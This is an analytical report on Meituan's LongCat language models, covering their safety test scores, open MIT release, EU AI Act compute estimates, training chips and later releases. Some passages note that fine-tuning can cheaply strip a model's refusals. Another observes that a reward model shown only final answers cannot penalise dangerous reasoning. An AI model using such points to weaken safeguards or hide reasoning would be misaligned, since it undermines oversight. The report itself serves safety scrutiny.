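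The lack of safety tests for tool use is the hardest omission to excuse. Meituan presented LongCat-Flash as an agentic model and reported five rows of scores for tool use. AgentHarm, which tests whether models refuse harmful tasks that take several steps, had already appeared at a conference in 2025, so Meituan didn't need to invent its own safety test for agents. It could also have added malicious users and prompt injections to the simulated environment it had built for training.

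## The open release, its reception and Meituan's later models

The weights of LongCat-Flash-Chat are free to download, so anyone with enough hardware can run the safety tests that Meituan left out. For the same reason, Meituan cannot control what others do to the model's safety training.

### What the licence allows

The MIT License is a software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the material it covers, for any purpose. Copies must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licensor gives no warranty and accepts no liability. Meituan adds in the model card that the licence grants no rights to its trademarks or patents. The standard MIT text doesn't mention patents, so Meituan's addition could matter to a company that wants to copy the model's design.

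In the card's usage section, Meituan warns that it hasn't designed or fully evaluated the model for every possible application, and that language models perform unevenly across languages. It asks developers to assess accuracy, safety and fairness before any sensitive or high-risk use. Developers and users are responsible for obeying the law, including rules on data protection, privacy and content safety.

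These warnings are not licence conditions, since Meituan also states that nothing in the card restricts the MIT License. A company that puts LongCat-Flash into a medical chatbot without testing it doesn't violate the licence, though it may break the law. Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, bans specific uses.

### Safety training after the download

Meituan can't recall downloaded copies of the model. If someone finds a serious flaw in how the model handles dangerous requests, Meituan can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, has shown 71,252 downloads of LongCat-Flash-Chat in a single month, although such counts include automated requests.

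Users can also retrain their copies. LongCat-Flash learned to refuse from example answers, and further training on different examples can teach it to comply. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training effort. A company can even weaken a model's refusals by accident when adapting it to a harmless task.

The model's size is the main obstacle to running or retraining it. At two bytes each, its 560 billion parameters take up 1.02 tebibytes, which is also the size of LongCat's repository for a later model with the same design. Running the model takes a server with many graphics processors, and retraining it takes more. Most hobbyists can't do either, but companies and well-funded criminals could. The published safety scores describe only the unmodified model, so they don't cover retrained versions.

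### The EU threshold

Regulators often use the number of operations in a training run as a rough guide to how risky a model might be. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token: about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For LongCat-Flash, this gives:

6 × 27 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate leaves out post-training and some smaller uses of compute. These would have to triple the total to bring it to 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

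Above that level, a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Below it, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the data summary. Meituan's model card contains neither, though Meituan could have published them elsewhere.

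These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a month before Meituan released the model. They required almost nothing on the subjects in the report's safety section, so that section was voluntary under EU law. Retraining is also lightly regulated. Under Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less than that.

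At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China, and Meituan wasn't among them. The model cards for LongCat-Flash-Chat, LongCat-Flash-Thinking and LongCat-2.0 don't mention a safety framework or any public commitment.

### Press reception

Reporters in September 2025 showed interest in a delivery company's language model, but little surprise. Caixin Global described Meituan as joining a "crowded field". OODA Loop's *Chinese delivery giant Meituan unleashes open-source AI model to take on Alibaba*, a brief that appears to summarise a South China Morning Post report, called Meituan the latest big Chinese technology company to release an open model. Later that month, VentureBeat opened a longer article by remarking that there was no shortage of powerful Chinese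 models, then explained why a food delivery company was building one.

VentureBeat was more impressed by the model's speed and cost, highlighting its output of over 100 tokens per second and the free daily allowance for developers, which Meituan had raised from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. The often-repeated figure of US$0.70 per million tokens is Meituan's cost estimate rather than a price.

VentureBeat also discussed safety, though for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, the reasoning model Meituan released in late September. It reported that the model scored 93.7 percent on "harmful content filtering" and 93.0 percent on "misinformation detection", and told corporate security teams that such scores "offer reassurance" that using the model doesn't increase risk.

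The scores don't support that conclusion. They come from Meituan's private queries, which VentureBeat didn't mention, and they measure how the model answers risky questions, not whether it can filter or detect anything. A corporate security team would also worry about prompt injection and leaked data, which the test doesn't clearly cover. The article also misreads at least one other result, describing VitaBench, the benchmark based on Meituan's own lines of business, as a test of biomedical knowledge.

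### Which chips did Meituan use?

In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, Meituan names Nvidia's H800 as the chip for running the finished model. For training, it mentions only "tens of thousands of accelerators", which could mean Nvidia's chips or Chinese ones. Whether the training chips were Nvidia's or Chinese matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of those rules, but a later version banned its export to China.

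The published numbers offer a clue. Spreading 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations over 30 days and 20,000 chips, the fewest that "tens of thousands" would normally mean, gives about 60 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to allow the same calculation for a run on H800s, and Meituan has done so for LongCat-2.0, which it trained on Chinese chips:

| Model | Training chips | Useful operations per chip per second |
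|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | About 340 trillion |
| LongCat-Flash | Not named | About 60 trillion, or less with more than 20,000 chips |
| LongCat-2.0 | Chinese | About 60 trillion, or less with more than 2 million chip-days |

So LongCat-Flash looks much more like the model trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a faster, less precise number format, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than five times. A bigger uncertainty is that Meituan may have counted its whole cluster, including chips it used for experiments rather than the main training run, in which case the calculation proves little.

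王 reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that Meituan began adapting its work to Chinese chips in 2023. The claim that LongCat-2.0 is the first Chinese model of its kind covers only models with at least a trillion parameters, so it doesn't rule out an earlier run of a smaller model on Chinese hardware. Meituan probably trained LongCat-Flash at least partly on Chinese chips, but it hasn't confirmed this.

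### Is Meituan an AI lab?

Meituan earns its money from local services, so it might seem unfair to expect it to do the safety work of a specialist AI developer. Its stated aims support this view. On its Hugging Face page, Meituan says LongCat's purpose is to make AI "more useful in the physical world". *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Wang Xing repeated in August 2026 that Meituan wouldn't become a "token factory". Meituan has built LongCat into Miaoshou (妙手), an assistant that analyses sales and helps manage shops for restaurant and bubble-tea chains.

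However, the scale of Meituan's work clearly makes it an AI developer. It trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 chips, according to 王, and it has released models for text, images, video, speech and mathematical proof. It also sells access to its models, despite Wang Xing's view of token factories.

Meituan's safety policy may concentrate on content because consumer platforms are used to moderating reviews and messages. But Meituan's business doesn't explain why tests of tool use are missing, since assistants that act for customers and shops are central to its plans.

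### LongCat-Flash-Thinking

Meituan released its first reasoning model within a month of LongCat-Flash-Chat. It has the same 560 billion parameters, but it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The four safety categories return in the technical report, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), with these scores:

| Category | LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
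|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93.7 | 84.3 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 64.8 | 56.8 | 44.3 |
| Criminal | 97.1 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 77.4 |
| Misinformation | 93.0 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 67.1 | 42.7 | 41.9 | 31.0 |
| Privacy | 98.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

All the models ran in thinking mode. Meituan's model came first in three categories, by much wider margins than LongCat-Flash-Chat had, and tied for third on Privacy. It scored 5 to 11 points higher than LongCat-Flash-Chat. The thinking versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 scored within 4 points of their non-thinking versions, so further training probably explains Meituan's improvement better than thinking alone does.

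Meituan describes that training only briefly. It trained separate versions of the model for science, coding and tool use, then merged their parameters. A final round of reinforcement learning was meant partly to stop the merged model from losing "core competencies like safety". So reinforcement learning had some role in the Thinking model's safety, which is more than Meituan disclosed about LongCat-Flash-Chat. But Meituan doesn't describe any safety data for this stage or explain how it rewarded safe answers.

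For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, Meituan used a reward model that was trained on preferences from people and other models and receives only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If Meituan also used it for safety, training could not have directly penalised dangerous material in the reasoning, which anyone running an open-weight model can read.

The report also helps explain the safety scores. Meituan calls the metric "accuracy" and praises the model's performance "in refusing to answer harmful or unethical queries". A refusal therefore seems to count as correct, at least for many queries, which makes the lack of an over-refusal test more serious. The Thinking report has no such test either, so readers cannot tell whether the model became better at recognising danger or merely more cautious.

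The two reports also probably didn't use identical tests. Meituan dropped hallucination from its description of Misinformation. The Privacy scores for LongCat-Flash-Chat and its rivals all fit a set of 83 queries, but two of the scores in the later report, 95.0 and 96.2, don't. The smallest set that fits both reports has 498 queries, and with that many, every model's number of failures in the first report would have to be a multiple of six, which would be a strange coincidence. More likely, Meituan changed the queries or left out some models' answers, perhaps because of technical errors.

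### Omni and Thinking-2601

The next two major releases made the model more useful as an assistant. LongCat-Flash-Omni accepts images, video and sound and can reply in speech. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) has separate evaluation headings for vision, audio, text and combinations of these, but none for safety. The missing heading is only weak evidence that safety wasn't tested, since the original report had no safety heading either. Still, typed queries can't test everything that matters in a model that accepts images and sound, such as whether it refuses a spoken request as reliably as a written one.

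In January 2026, Meituan followed with a reasoning model designed to use tools. The abstract and introduction of the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describe training in more than 10,000 simulated environments across over 20 domains, with up to 32,000 running at once, but they don't mention safety.

Real tools and users are imperfect, so Meituan added noise to these environments and increased it as training went on. Meituan presents the noise as a way to make the model more reliable, not as a defence against prompt injection.

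### LongCat-2.0 and LongCat-2.5

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. Meituan trained it on Chinese chips and hasn't named their maker. However, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company said it used a Huawei communication library, which suggests that Huawei made the chips.

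The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives scores for coding, tool use, search, writing, mathematics and science, but it leaves out the four safety categories, gives no other safety scores and doesn't describe any safety training. Its only safety content is the earlier usage warning, repeated word for word. Meituan also advertises that the model works well with Claude Code and OpenClaw, programs that let a model edit files and run commands on a user's computer. LongCat-2.0 can therefore do more damage than LongCat-Flash-Chat, but its card has less information about safety.

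LongCat-2.5 followed on 2 November, with the same number of parameters, and can understand images and video. Meituan released the weights a week later, again under the MIT License. 第一财经's *美团LongCat-2.5开源* (2026) notes that companies can deploy the model commercially and train it further without asking permission. According to TechNode, Meituan improves the model by turning failures that real agents encounter into repeatable training tasks. The same method could also cover unsafe actions, but TechNode mentions only gaps in performance.

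For American buyers, the model's country of origin may matter more than its safety scores. Franzen (2026), in *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision*, reports that US federal civilian agencies have orders to remove DeepSeek's technology, even when another company supplies it. An open licence would not exempt a model from such a rule. Franzen found no federal restriction naming Meituan as of 9 November.

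The newer models also come much closer to the EU threshold. The LongCat-2.0 card gives a total of more than 35 trillion training tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just over the threshold, but too close to be sure. 王 gives 30 trillion tokens, which would put the total at about 8.6 × 10²⁴. The formula may also overstate the total if some of the 48 billion active parameters belong to lookup tables, which take very little computation to use.

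LongCat-2.5 is more likely to exceed the threshold. 秦 reports that Meituan developed it from LongCat-2.0 and trained it on several trillion tokens of very long text. If Meituan started from the LongCat-2.0 weights, each trillion tokens added at least 0.03 × 10²⁵ operations to the earlier total. The exemptions for open models don't apply above the threshold. Unless Meituan could persuade the Commission that such a model poses no systemic risk, offering it in the EU would require adversarial testing, which Meituan never reported for LongCat-Flash.
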